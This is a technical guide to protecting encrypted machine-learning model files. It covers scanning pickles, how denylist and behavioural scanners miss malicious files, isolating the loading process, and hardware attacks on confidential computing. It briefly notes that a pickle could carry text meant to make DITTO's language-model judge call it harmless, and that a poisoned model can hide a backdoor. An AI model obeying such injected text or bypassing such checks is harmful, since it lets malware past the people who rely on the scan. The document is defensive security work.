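A scanner inspects a model file for signs of malicious content, such as calls to dangerous functions. It finds nothing in ciphertext, so the owner has to scan the model before encrypting it or after decrypting it.

### Before encryption or after decryption

Scanning before encryption is simpler because the scanner doesn't need the key. It also lets the team reject a malicious file before anyone signs it. But months may pass before a server loads the model. In that time, somebody could replace the file, and the scanner's developers may learn to detect attacks it used to miss.

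Scanning after decryption applies the current rules to the bytes that the server is about to load, but it gives another program access to the plaintext. It also delays every start, though usually not by much. Qin and colleagues measured averages of 0.16 to 0.25 seconds per model for three common scanners. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, report a median of 12.3 seconds for their scanner ModelShield, which runs the model and records its behavior.

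| | Before encryption | After decryption |
|---|---|---|
| Who needs the key | Nobody | The scanner, or a program that decrypts the model for it |
| What can change before loading | The file, the scanner's rules and the software on the server | Very little, if the scan takes place just before loading |
| How to tie the result to the loaded bytes | Record the file's hash, sign the record, and compare the hash after decryption | Scan the same memory buffer that goes to the loader |

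For a scan before encryption, the record could look like this:

```json
{
  "file": "model.pt",
  "sha256": "<hash of the plaintext>",
  "scanner": "PickleScan 1.0.4",
  "scan_date": "2026-12-01",
  "pickles_read": 1,
  "findings": 0
}
```

After decrypting the model, the server verifies the signature on the scan record, hashes the plaintext and refuses to load the file if the result differs from the hash in the record. The record must contain the hash of the plaintext because the ciphertext changes whenever the owner re-encrypts the model. The scanner version and scan date in the record show which models need another scan when new rules come out.

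A scheduled job can decrypt archived models and scan them again. Because the job needs permission to decrypt every model, it is an attractive target, so it should run on an isolated machine and return only the scan results.

Owners have to choose between these two times only if they use file-level encryption. With full-disk or standard cloud storage encryption, any scanner with permission to read the file receives the plaintext.

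Owners who don't want to upload a confidential model to an online scanner can instead look up its hash on VirusTotal, a service that combines dozens of antivirus programs. The hash must still be computed from the plaintext, and the lookup only finds files that somebody has submitted before. In *SafePickle*, Ohayon, Gilkarov and Dubin (2026) looked up malicious pickle files from Hugging Face this way, and VirusTotal recognized only about 8 percent of them.

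### Clean results for files that nobody scanned

Many scanners report a file they can't read in almost the same way as a file they have checked. Digregorio and colleagues demonstrated this on Hugging Face, with the company's permission. They uploaded working attacks on the Keras and Skops flaws they had discovered, several weeks after the flaws became public, along with some ordinary Keras models for comparison. Each attack opened a command shell. Hugging Face checked the files with PickleScan, the antivirus program ClamAV, and scanners from the security companies Protect AI and JFrog. ClamAV, which isn't designed for attacks of this kind, reported "No issue" for every file. The other results included these:

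| Uploaded files | PickleScan | Protect AI | JFrog | Final label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two malicious Skops files | not a pickle | No issue | not a model | Safe |
| A malicious pickle with the extension `.skops` | not a pickle | Unsafe | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| A `.keras` file that exploits CVE-2025-1550 | not a pickle | Unsafe | No issue | Unsafe |
| A `.keras` file with a malicious Lambda layer | not a pickle | No issue | Unsafe | Unsafe |
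| Two Keras files with a Lambda layer that does nothing | not a pickle | Suspicious | Unsafe | Unsafe |
| Two Keras files without a Lambda layer | not a pickle | No issue | No issue | Safe |

None of the scanners supported the Skops format, so the "Safe" label on the two malicious Skops files meant only that no scanner had examined them properly. JFrog also reported malicious code in the harmless Lambda layers, even though they did nothing.

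Hugging Face uses the most severe result as the final label. This helped with the two malicious `.keras` files in the table, which one scanner caught and the other missed, but a false alarm from one scanner is also enough to label a harmless model "Unsafe".

Such labels influence people. In the survey by Digregorio and colleagues, 39 of 53 respondents said they would feel more comfortable loading a model from a hub that scans its files.

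PickleScan flagged the malicious pickle when its extension was `.pkl`, `.pt`, `.h5` or `.onnx`, but reported the same file as "not a pickle" when the extension was `.skops`, `.keras` or `.json`. If a program decrypts a model into a temporary file for scanning and names it `model.dec` or `tmp4821`, the scanner may therefore skip it.

A scanning pipeline needs a separate result for files the scanner can't read, and it should block those files just as it blocks flagged ones. Qin and colleagues counted such files separately in their tests and found that ModelScan, Protect AI's open-source scanner, failed to analyze 218 of 1,051 models. A pipeline that counted those failures as passes would have approved about a fifth of the models without a scan.

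A team can check its pipeline with a harmless file that the scanner should flag, such as a pickle that calls `eval` on the text `1+1`. The file should go through the same encryption, storage and decryption as a real model. If the scanner doesn't flag the file, it is probably reading ciphertext or skipping the file.

### Denylists and the functions they miss

ModelScan and PickleScan read a pickle's opcodes without executing them and collect the names of the functions and classes the file would import. ModelScan compares these names with a denylist. PickleScan combines a denylist with a list of safe names, and Hugging Face's version shows the user any names on neither list.

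Denylists are incomplete because Python's libraries contain many ordinary-looking functions that call a dangerous function internally. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) searched for such functions in Python's standard library and in NumPy, SymPy and pandas, three libraries that machine-learning software often uses. Their program checked whether a function's arguments could reach a dangerous operation, had a language model write a test for each candidate, and ran the tests. With some manual work, they found 133 functions that an attacker could use, for example to run code or to read or write files.

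Liu and colleagues put each function into a standard pickle that all four tested scanners could read, so any miss was due to the scanner's rules. Protect AI's online scanner did best but missed 89 percent of the functions. ModelScan, PickleScan and Hugging Face's version of PickleScan missed nearly all of them.

The researchers found two other weaknesses in the scanners. Machine-learning libraries can open many kinds of archive and compressed file, and a scanner that can't unpack one of them can't check the pickle inside. All four scanners missed 19 of the 22 ways in which five libraries load a pickle. Some malformed files also crashed a scanner but could still be loaded by the framework. Seven of the nine such errors stopped every scanner, which is another reason to treat a scanner crash as a failed check.

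The vendors fixed some of these problems. Protect AI updated its online scanner and paid $6,000 in bounties, though it still had more than 40 reports to review when the paper came out. The Keras developers closed one of the loading paths in version 3.9.0. NVIDIA closed one path in its NeMo toolkit but postponed a decision on another for a year because fixing it would have made the software unusable.

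Open-source scanners still missed most of the functions in 2026. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) tested them on 57 published models that use functions from the earlier study. PickleScan flagged seven and ModelScan none. Both had been updated to detect some older attacks that used well-known functions, but adding individual names to a denylist doesn't help with functions that nobody has reported yet.

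### Fickling's allowlist

Fickling, a scanner from Trail of Bits, flags every import that isn't on a list of safe ones. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* explains how the company made a list for machine learning. The developers examined 3,000 pickle files from the most downloaded Hugging Face repositories and approved only imports that met four conditions. An approved import can't:

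- run code or lead to code execution
- read or change an object's attributes or items
- import or obtain other Python objects
- start another deserialization.

A program can also enforce this list when it loads a model file, by adding one line of code. In the company's own test, Fickling caught every malicious file and cleared 99 percent of the harmless ones. This test was easier than checking unfamiliar models because the harmless files came from Hugging Face, like those used to build the allowlist, and the developers made the malicious files by injecting payloads into harmless ones.

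Other researchers got far more false alarms than Trail of Bits did. Fickling flagged 99.5 percent of the harmless models it could scan in Qin and colleagues' test, and 2,834 of 3,000 in Pradhan and colleagues' test. They probably used a different allowlist from Trail of Bits, which tested the one it had made for machine learning. Qin and colleagues describe a default allowlist that permits only a few built-in names, such as `set` and `bool`. Anyone who runs Fickling with the default list should expect an alarm for almost every real model.

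### Observing what a model does

Behavioral scanners load the model in a controlled environment and record its system calls (requests to the operating system). An early example, ModelTracer, treats certain calls as signs of an attack, including opening a network connection or starting another program. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026) points out that a library can make the same calls when a harmless model imports it. According to Ali and Case, 84 percent of the models flagged in ModelTracer's original study were false alarms. But when Pradhan and colleagues tested it on 3,000 popular text-generation models, it raised no false alarms, so its accuracy seems to depend heavily on the models and the libraries they need.

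ModelShield reduces false alarms by looking for sequences of calls. For example, it flags a model that reads a file of login keys only if the model also connects to an outside address and sends roughly the same amount of data there. ModelShield has 195 such patterns, and it records which calls happened while the framework was loading or running the model. It also generates a suitable input to run the model on, such as a random image, because some attacks begin only when somebody uses the model.

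Ali and Case tested ModelShield on the collection of 252 harmless and 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had assembled for PickleBall. It raised no false alarms but missed 37 of the malicious models:

| Reason for the miss | Models |
|---|---|
| The payload did nothing harmful, and in most cases only printed text | 23 |
| The payload needed missing packages or Windows | 9 |
| The payload was broken or referred to a missing file | 4 |
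| The model was harmless and had the wrong label | 1 |

ModelShield would also mark the toy pickle that prints a greeting as safe, which is reasonable if the aim is to find actual harm. More seriously, it can only detect what happens during the test. The payload in Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle demonstration checked the computer's time zone before acting, and a similar payload might do nothing on the scanning machine.

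A behavioral scanner runs any code an attacker has hidden in the model, so the decryption key must not be on the same machine. A separate program on another machine should decrypt the model and send the scanner only the plaintext.

### Classifiers and language models

Ohayon and colleagues trained classifiers to recognize malicious pickles by how often each opcode occurs. For every type of opcode *i*, SafePickle calculates its share of the file:

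fᵢ = (number of opcodes of type *i*) / (number of all opcodes)

The toy pickle that prints a greeting contains 29 opcodes. One is REDUCE, so its share is 1/29, or 3.4 percent. The classifier uses only these shares, not function names. If the pickle called `exec` instead of `print`, every share would stay the same. SafePickle can therefore detect the unusual structure that malicious files tend to have, but not whether a particular call is dangerous.

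The training data consisted of 648 harmless and 79 malicious files from Hugging Face. On files held back for testing, the best classifier detected 87.5 percent of the malicious files and cleared 96.9 percent of the harmless ones. These percentages are consistent with a test set containing only 16 malicious files, two of which the classifier missed, so the true detection rate could be quite different.

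The paper's main comparison also overstates SafePickle's advantage. It uses F1 scores, which combine missed attacks and false alarms, and gives SafePickle 90 and the best existing scanner 63. But the published percentages imply that SafePickle's figure averages the scores for malicious and harmless files, while the other scanners' figures are for malicious files alone. Calculated the same way as theirs, SafePickle's score would be about 82.

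The same classifier did worse on the PickleBall collection, which it had not trained on. It detected 93 percent of the malicious files but cleared only 60.8 percent of the harmless ones. PickleScan detected 97 percent and cleared 93 percent. However, SafePickle detected all nine files that Ohayon and colleagues recreated from Liu and colleagues' evasive examples. It may therefore be useful to supplement a scanner that checks names.

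DITTO, the scanner that Qin and colleagues built, uses a language model to judge how a file uses a suspicious function. It works as follows:

1. It lets the framework's own loading code find and unpack the pickle, which avoids the problem of unsupported archives.
2. It simulates the pickle's instructions without executing the dangerous ones.
3. It extracts the steps that involve unfamiliar functions.
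4. It asks the language model whether those steps fit the normal rebuilding of a model.

This lets DITTO clear a file that uses `getattr` to fetch part of a layer, whereas scanners that look only at names flag it. In a test with 92 malicious and 959 harmless models, DITTO caught every malicious model and raised an average of seven false alarms per run. Its accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. With GPT-4.1-nano, it missed 24 malicious models, mostly harmless demonstrations, and with Gemini-3.1-flash-lite it made no mistakes.

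An attacker could include text in the pickle meant to make the language model classify the file as harmless. DITTO resisted this in a preliminary test, but the test had only one example, which is too little to rely on. Qin and colleagues ran the language model through an outside provider. Doing the same with a confidential model would send details from the decrypted file to another company, so a locally run language model would be a better choice.

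### Harmful code outside the model file

Pradhan and colleagues created 3,000 malicious models in which the pickle calls a function whose dangerous code is somewhere else. The victim also has to install a Python package or download a separate file that provides the function. The researchers compared five tools on these models and on 3,000 popular harmless ones:

| Tool | Malicious models flagged | Harmless models flagged |
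|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 0 | 0 |
| ModelScan | 0 | 0 |
| PyTorch's `weights_only` loader | 2,039 | 54 |
| ModelTracer | 2,681 | 0 |
| Fickling | 3,000 | 2,834 |

A third of the malicious models, 1,000 in all, relied on a tampered version of a module that allowlists normally trust. PyTorch's restricted loader stopped only 39 of them, because it permits the name that appears in the pickle. The researchers also patched Fickling and the restricted loader to check whether the Python installation has been altered, which improved both tools.

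An attacker who can get someone to install a malicious package can usually run code without a pickle, so the results are less alarming than they look. They do expose a gap in scanning before encryption, though. The hash in a scan record shows that the model is unchanged, but it doesn't cover the packages on the server. If a model comes with a `requirements.txt` file, which lists packages to install, the team should also review those packages and install only the versions it has approved.

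### Why the tests disagree

Two of the 2026 studies tested the same scanners on overlapping collections of models. Ali and Case used the 84 malicious and 252 harmless models from PickleBall. Qin and colleagues corrected one wrong label in that set and added 715 other models, most of them harmless. Their error rates include only the models that each scanner could read.

| Scanner | Malicious models missed, Ali and Case | False alarms, Ali and Case | Malicious models missed, Qin and colleagues | False alarms, Qin and colleagues |
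|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 9 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan | 5 of 84 | 16 of 252 (6.3%) | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 82 of 84 | 252 of 252 (100%) | 1.2% | 99.5% |

PickleScan's false-alarm rate was more than four times higher in the second test. The added models don't explain the increase, because PickleScan flagged only 25.4 percent of the harmless ones among them, so it must have flagged a larger share of the harmless PickleBall models. A likely reason is that Qin and colleagues counted its warnings about unknown names as alarms, while Ali and Case counted only names on its denylist. That would also explain why PickleScan missed no malicious models in the second test. Fickling missed almost all the malicious models in one test and almost none in the other. Ali and Case report that it couldn't parse PyTorch archives and crashed on some opcodes, so their result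 probably depends more on how they ran it than on its allowlist. A team that wants to know how a scanner will perform should test it on a sample of its own models.

Ali and Case also scanned 105,000 models that users uploaded to Hugging Face between March 25 and May 5, 2026. ModelShield found 41 malicious ones, including a reverse shell that had been downloaded 108 times and gone undetected for three days. ModelScan flagged 29 percent of the 41, PickleScan 56 percent, Fickling 80 percent, and ModelAudit, another scanner that doesn't run the model, 93 percent. The comparison favors ModelShield because it leaves out any malicious models that ModelShield missed.

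### What a clean or flagged result is worth

Malicious models are rare, so even a fairly accurate scanner will raise mostly false alarms. Suppose that one model in 2,500 is malicious, which is close to the rate that Ali and Case found. Suppose also that a scanner flags 90 percent of malicious models and 5 percent of harmless ones. For 100,000 models, the expected results are:

| | Flagged | Clean | Total |
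|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| Harmless | 4,998 | 94,962 | 99,960 |
| Total | 5,034 | 94,966 | 100,000 |

About one in 140 of the flagged models is malicious (36 of 5,034). Of the models reported clean, about one in 24,000 is malicious, so a model with a clean result is about a tenth as likely to be malicious as it was before the scan. If the scanner had received ciphertext instead, it would have reported all 100,000 models clean, and one in 2,500 of them would still be malicious.

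In general, if *p* is the share of malicious models, *d* the detection rate and *a* the false-alarm rate, the chance that a flagged model is malicious is:

*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*a*)

Raising the detection rate to 100 percent would still leave this chance below 1 percent, but reducing the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 0.1 percent would raise it to 26 percent. The starting probability matters just as much. If a new account has uploaded a copy of a famous model under a slightly different name, a reviewer might already put the chance of an attack at one in ten. A flag from the same scanner would raise that chance to two in three.

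Published scan totals are easy to misread for this reason. Digregorio and colleagues write that by April 2025, Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions in 1.41 million Hugging Face repositories and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. If all of those models were malicious and each was in a separate repository, one repository in 27 would be malicious, more than 90 times the rate that Ali and Case found. Most of the issues are probably risky but legitimate features, like the harmless Lambda layers. Qin and colleagues inspected 21 files that Hugging Face had labeled "unsafe" and found no malicious code.

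A reviewer should find out which function or layer caused an alarm and how the file uses it before deciding whether to reject the model. Dismissing alarms without looking would miss the few real ones.

The example assumes that attackers don't adapt to the scanner, but an attacker can run a public scanner on a malicious file and change the file until it passes. The detection rate for that file is then zero, so a clean result is almost no evidence that the file is safe. A team should therefore keep `weights_only` on even for models that have passed a scan.

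## Isolating the loading process and guarding the decrypted model

Since a malicious model can pass a scan, a company has to limit what the file's code can reach when it runs. It also has to protect the decrypted weights from anyone who controls the machine.

### What code in a model file can reach

The program that loads a model has usually also fetched the key and decrypted the file, so the key is in memory that code embedded in the model file can read. Deleting the key variable before loading the model helps little. Python doesn't overwrite the memory behind a deleted variable, and the program normally still has the credentials it used to get the key, so the embedded code can request the key again.

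The damage depends on what those credentials allow. Suppose a company has 40 models, each with its own data key, and encrypts all 40 data keys with one master key. A service that loads model 7 needs only that model's data key. If its credentials let it decrypt all 40 data keys and read the whole storage folder, code hidden in model 7 can obtain all 40 models. Giving each model its own master key, or restricting the service's permission to model 7's data key, would limit the loss to that model. With CryptoTensors, the code may find the master key already in memory.

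Cloud credentials are often easier to steal than keys. Many cloud machines can reach a metadata server, an internal address that gives temporary credentials to any program that requests them. The Hacker News (2026) describes how Unit 42, a security research group, exploited this in Google's Vertex AI platform. A flaw caused the victim's software to upload a model to a storage bucket that the attacker controlled. Vertex AI read the file about 2.5 seconds later, but the attacker's script replaced it with a malicious pickle in 1.4 seconds. The pickle ran in the serving container and took a token from the metadata server. In Unit 42's test environment, that token also gave access to other models in the same Google-managed project.

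Checking a signature before loading would have exposed the replacement, but it would not have helped in Unit 42's *ModeLeak* scenario, where a team unknowingly deploys a poisoned public model. That one model led to the theft of all the other fine-tuned models in the environment. Google has fixed the flaws behind ModeLeak, but any service that gives its loading process broad credentials can have the same problem.

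### Separating the key from the loader

A safer design uses a decryptor, which has the key but never deserializes anything, and a loading process, which deserializes the file but has no key. It works as follows:

1. The operator starts the loading process under its own account, with no credentials, no network access and no permission to write to disk.
2. The decryptor fetches the ciphertext and the data key. It decrypts the model and checks the tags, signature, hash and version.
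3. The decryptor puts the plaintext in a block of memory, makes the block unchangeable, and gives the loading process access to it.
4. The loading process deserializes the model and returns only the tensors, in the safetensors layout.
5. The loading process exits. A separate server process, which has never opened the original file, loads the tensors into architecture code that the company has reviewed.

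On Linux, the decryptor can carry out step 3 without creating a file on disk:

```python
import fcntl, os, socket

fd = os.memfd_create("model", os.MFD_CLOEXEC | os.MFD_ALLOW_SEALING)
with open(os.dup(fd), "wb") as f:
    f.write(plain)
fcntl.fcntl(fd, fcntl.F_ADD_SEALS,
            fcntl.F_SEAL_WRITE | fcntl.F_SEAL_GROW
            | fcntl.F_SEAL_SHRINK | fcntl.F_SEAL_SEAL)
socket.send_fds(channel, [b"model"], [fd])
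```

Here `plain` is the verified plaintext and `channel` is a local socket between the two processes. The seals prevent either process from changing the bytes after the check. The last line gives the loading process access to this one block of memory, so it doesn't need permission to open any folder. It has to move to the start of the file before reading. For a large model, the decryptor can write each verified piece directly into the block instead of holding a second copy in `plain`.

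Building this with Python's `multiprocessing` module can undo the separation. By default, Python versions before 3.14 on Linux start a new process by copying the current one, including any key in its memory. The module also transfers objects with pickle. If a compromised loading process sends its result back through a `multiprocessing` queue, the receiving process unpickles it and may run the attacker's code in the process that holds the key. Sending raw bytes in the safetensors layout instead of pickled objects avoids this.

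An operator could start the loading process in a Docker container like this:

```
docker run --network none --read-only --user 10001 --cap-drop ALL \
  --security-opt no-new-privileges --memory 48g --pids-limit 200 \
  -v /run/handoff:/run/handoff:ro model-loader
```

The mounted folder contains only the socket. `--network none` also cuts off the metadata server, which would stay reachable behind a firewall rule that blocks only internet addresses. The limits on memory and processes keep a malicious file from exhausting the machine. The command doesn't set a time limit, but one is worth adding.

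The team can test the setup by loading harmless pickles. One could list the names of the environment variables, another could try to connect to the company's own test server, and a third could try to create an empty file. The list should contain nothing secret, and the connection and file creation should fail.

Some models can't be reduced to tensors, such as a scikit-learn model, which may consist of many kinds of Python object. The process that loads such a model has to keep running and make the predictions itself, still without keys or network access. A front-end program sends it inputs and receives outputs in a fixed, simple format such as JSON.

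### What containers, filters and virtual machines stop

A separate account prevents the loading process from reading the decryptor's files and memory, provided it has no administrator rights. Other barriers limit the damage further:

| Barrier | What it stops | What can get past it |
|---|---|---|
| Container | Access to the host's files and processes, and to the network if the operator turns it off | Flaws in the operating system's kernel, which the container shares with the host, and access to anything the operator mounts in the container |
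| System-call filter | Whole types of request to the kernel, such as opening a connection or starting a program | Misuse of the calls that the loader needs |
| Virtual machine | Attacks that rely on sharing the host's kernel, because the virtual machine has its own | Flaws in the hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, and access through any attached network or device |

Administrator rights inside a container make kernel flaws easier to exploit, and a loader doesn't need them. *Attacking Cloud Service Providers* describes a test in which the security company Wiz uploaded to Hugging Face a copy of the language model GPT-2 with a reverse shell in its pickle. It reports that Hugging Face's scanner flagged the model, but the platform still ran the code, as administrator of the container. Flagging a model therefore needs to block loading, and the loader should run under an ordinary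 account whatever the scan finds.

System-call filters work best when they are strict. Docker's default filter blocks only a few dozen of more than 300 calls, because it has to suit almost any program. A loading process can import its libraries first and then apply a much tighter filter that allows little beyond reading its input, managing memory and writing its result. Such a filter can block all attempts to open files, but it can't select files by name because it receives only the memory address where the name is stored. File permissions have to control which files the process can open.

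A process that uses a GPU needs access to its driver, which is large and complex kernel code. Converting a model to safetensors doesn't require a GPU, so the loading process can run without one.

Virtual machines provide the strongest separation of the three, but their hypervisors also have flaws. The Hacker News' *Linux KVM Flaw CVE-2026-99312 Lets Guest VMs Access Host Memory* (2026) reports that researchers read about 127 GB of a DigitalOcean server's memory from inside their own virtual machine. On a shared server, that memory can include the decrypted models and keys in other customers' virtual machines. The hypervisor, KVM, kept using a memory page after freeing it. The page held the table the processor uses to determine which parts of the host's memory a virtual machine may use, so the researchers could fill it with their own entries.

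The flaw affects only AMD servers with nested virtualization, which lets a virtual machine run another one inside it. Operators can install the fixed kernel of November 2026 or turn nested virtualization off. The researchers started with administrator access inside their virtual machine. Code from a model file that runs under an ordinary account in a container would first have to gain that access. This is a good reason to run the container inside a virtual machine.

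### What a compromised loading process can still do

Malicious code in the loading process can alter the tensors it returns, as in Trail of Bits' Sleepy Pickle demonstrations, and the server process will load the altered weights like any others. In Dark Reading's *'Sleepy Pickle' Exploit Subtly Poisons ML Models*, David Brauchler of the security company NCC Group suggests converting pickles to safetensors in a sandbox such as AWS Lambda, a service that runs short programs on demand. He rightly calls this a "Band-Aid", because the weights may contain a backdoor from the start, but conversion does ensure that the attacker's code stops running when the loading process exits. A team that uses Lambda should give the function no permissions beyond the file it converts, because Lambda places the function's credentials in environment variables.

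If the loading process keeps running to make predictions, its code can hide stolen information in the answers. A 256-bit key is 32 bytes long and fits in a single answer, while leaking a 14-gigabyte model at 2,000 bytes per answer would take seven million answers. Keeping keys out of the process prevents the most damaging leak, and limits on the number and length of answers slow the theft of the model. These limits protect a small adapter file less, since 20 megabytes would fit in 10,000 answers.

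The application should treat the model's answers as untrusted text, even if the model file was reviewed. Trail of Bits warns that if an application displays answers in a format that can contain JavaScript, a compromised model could insert a script that runs in users' browsers. Escaping the text before displaying it prevents this. Brauchler recommends designing applications so that a misbehaving model can't harm users or company systems, which also helps against undetected backdoors.

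### Recovering decrypted weights from memory

The weights are in plaintext while a model runs, so someone with administrator rights on the machine can copy them from the program's memory, or use debugging software to watch the functions that decrypt, load and release the model. This matters most for models on phones and other devices that the attacker owns.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, measured the problem in Android apps from the US and China. They collected 46,753 apps and found models in 1,468 of them. In 602 of these, or 41 percent, the models had no encryption at all. To identify encrypted files, the researchers calculated how evenly each file used the 256 possible byte values, since ciphertext looks random. They then tried to recover encrypted models while the apps were running:

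| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Models that appeared to be encrypted and that the researchers selected | 82 |
| Models that they got an app to use | 29 |
| Models that they recovered from memory | 18 |
| Apps that contained the recovered models | 347 |

The success rate was 62 percent among the models that ran. The paper gives 66 percent, which doesn't match its counts. Most of the other 53 models were never really tested, many because they belonged to lending or banking apps that required a local phone number or bank account. The sample also favored popular models, so the rate may not apply to encrypted models in general.

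Sun and colleagues describe 15 recovered models individually. They captured 12 of these when the app released the memory that contained them without first erasing the plaintext. Overwriting a decryption buffer as soon as the framework has finished with it would prevent this kind of capture, although the framework's own copy of the weights would remain. One app encrypted its models and then encrypted the archive that contained them, but the extra encryption didn't help because the app still had to produce the plaintext.

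These results are out of date because apps and protections have changed. In *THEMIS*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tried the same method in a pilot study of several apps, and it failed on nearly half of the encrypted models. Some models recovered from memory lacked the input and output descriptions needed to use them. In other cases, the apps used unfamiliar decryption functions, and the researchers captured buffers that didn't contain a valid model.

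Custom decryption functions only delay someone who is willing to study the app, and Huang and colleagues recovered missing descriptions by recording what the apps did while using their models. The failures therefore don't show that encryption now protects half of all models from their users. Huang and colleagues propose adding a watermark, a hidden response to a secret input, so that an owner can recognize a stolen model. They watermarked the models in 327 of 403 apps. A watermark may help in an ownership dispute, but it doesn't prevent theft.

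In *Breaking SafetyCore*, Guyomard, Mauvisseau and Paindavoine (2025) studied an Android service that detects nudity in images. They found its model in the service's downloaded files through static analysis, without having to run anything. The file was in plaintext, with the format's usual identifier, `TFL3`, near its start, so the paper isn't evidence that anyone defeated encryption.

The study is more informative about what a thief can do afterward. Guyomard and colleagues used the model to calculate small changes to an image that would cause the service to misclassify it. The model stored its weights as 8-bit integers, which didn't protect it, because the file also contained the numbers needed to convert them back:

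*w* ≈ *s* × (*q* − *z*)

Here *q* is the stored integer, *s* is a scale factor and *z* is the integer that represents zero. With *s* = 0.02 and *z* = 10, a stored 35 becomes a weight of about 0.5. If a model's security depends on users being unable to examine it, the owner should keep it on a server.

On a server, the owner can at least prevent accidental copies. When a program crashes, the operating system may write the program's entire memory to a file called a core dump, and a crash-reporting tool may upload that file to another company. A model server's core dump can contain both the weights and the key. On Linux, a process can mark itself as non-dumpable, which prevents ordinary core dumps and stops other programs under the same account from attaching a debugger, though an administrator can still attach one.

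### Encrypted memory and attestation

Confidential computing is designed to protect a program from the machine's administrator as well. The processor encrypts a virtual machine's memory with a key that the hypervisor and host operating system never have. AMD's version is called SEV-SNP, and Intel's is called TDX. Intel's older SGX protects part of a program instead of a whole virtual machine, and OpenVINO suggests it for guarding the secrets used to decrypt a model.

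The processor can also produce an attestation report, a signed statement of which software the virtual machine started with. A key service can require such a report before it releases a model's key:

1. As the virtual machine starts, the processor computes a hash of its software, called the measurement.
2. The key service sends the virtual machine a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old report.
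3. The virtual machine creates a new key pair. It requests a report that contains the measurement, the random number and a hash of its public key.
4. The key service checks that the processor's signature leads back to the manufacturer, that the measurement belongs to approved software, that debugging is off, and that the firmware is recent.
5. If everything matches, the key service encrypts the data key with the virtual machine's public key and sends it.
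6. The virtual machine decrypts the data key and then the model, inside encrypted memory.

CryptoTensors' key broker allows for this kind of check. An owner who builds such a service must also make sure the key goes to the machine that produced the report. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar on attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. An attacker could redirect a connection so that the client checked a genuine server's report but encrypted its data for a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented the attack. The protocol establishes which software is running but not where, so checking the processor against an approved list would be a sensible addition.

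Graphics chips need their own protection, since they do most of a model's calculations. NVIDIA's H100 was the first widely available graphics chip with confidential computing. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), the H100 encrypts data moving between the processor and the graphics chip, but not the chip's own memory or the fast links between graphics chips. NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation encrypts those too. In 2025, only Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud offered the H100's confidential mode for production use, and no cloud provider offered it for Blackwell's B100.

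Phones are further behind in using protected hardware for models, and Huang and colleagues describe its adoption on mobile devices as limited. Sun and colleagues found in 2020 that 54 percent of apps with models used the phone's graphics chip, which protected environments couldn't easily access.

### The cost on current graphics chips

For servers, the cost in speed no longer rules confidential computing out. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same workloads with protection on and off, on a server with Intel TDX and eight Blackwell B200 chips:

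| Workload | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Language model on one chip, with optimized software | Under 1% |
| Language model on one chip, with standard software settings | About 35–39% |
| Large language model on four chips | About 1.5% |
| Large language model on eight chips | About 3% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

Most of the difference comes from how the software sends work to the graphics chip. Confidential computing also encrypts the command channel, which raised the time for each submission from 3.45 to 15.7 microseconds. Asad and Grunseid built a test program that made about 181 submissions for each step of generating text. Confidential computing increased the time per step from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. When they used a feature called CUDA graphs to combine all the submissions into one, the time rose only from 2.5 to 2.6 milliseconds.

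Loading a model is also slower. Data reaches each graphics chip at about 10 GB per second because a single processor core handles the encryption. At that rate, 60 GB of weights take at least six seconds to load. Adding threads doesn't help, but the server can load several chips in parallel.

Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, a company whose name suggests a commercial interest in low figures. But their method of changing only the protection setting is sound, and they publish the bad results along with the good ones. They measured only one type of server and left out the time for attestation and starting the virtual machine. Companies should therefore test their own software, especially if they use standard settings. The benchmark also assumed that the hardware was secure, which recent attacks cast doubt on.

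### Attacks on the hardware in 2025 and 2026

Several attacks require someone to open the server. In October 2025, researchers presented TEE.fail, which places a small device between a memory chip and its slot and records the encrypted traffic. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) notes that the attack takes three minutes and also requires control of the operating system's kernel. The Hacker News (2025) reports that the researchers extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines. An attacker can use such a key to sign false attestation reports. The researchers also used the keys to pass NVIDIA's attestation while running AI workloads with no protection.

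*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes an attack that uses a device with $159 worth of parts to drop some of the processor's writes to memory, leaving the old contents in place. The attack works because the memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP keeps data secret but doesn't check that it is current. This is similar to an attacker restoring an old version of a signed model whose signature is still valid. On TDX, the researchers used stale data to gain access to protected settings. They could then switch a virtual machine to debug mode and read its memory, or give a malicious virtual machine the measurement of a trusted one.

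Manufacturers and researchers disagree about whether confidential computing should protect against such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that AMD plans no fix for TEE.fail, because physical attacks are outside what SEV-SNP is meant to prevent. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that confidential computing is supposed to protect data even from the cloud provider, whose technicians can reach the servers. The researchers' argument is stronger for an owner who distrusts the provider's staff. An owner who mainly worries about remote intruders or other customers can give these attacks less weight.

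Other attacks require control of the host's software but no physical access to the data center. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) describes two that researchers published in November 2026. Mior interferes with SEV-SNP as the server starts. Normally, a security processor on the chip fills in a table that records the owner of each memory page. The attacker redirects those writes to a graphics card, so part of the real table stays empty and the hypervisor can change its protections. In all 1,000 attempts, the researchers then turned on debugging for a protected virtual machine and read its memory. They could also make a malicious virtual machine report the measurement of a harmless one.

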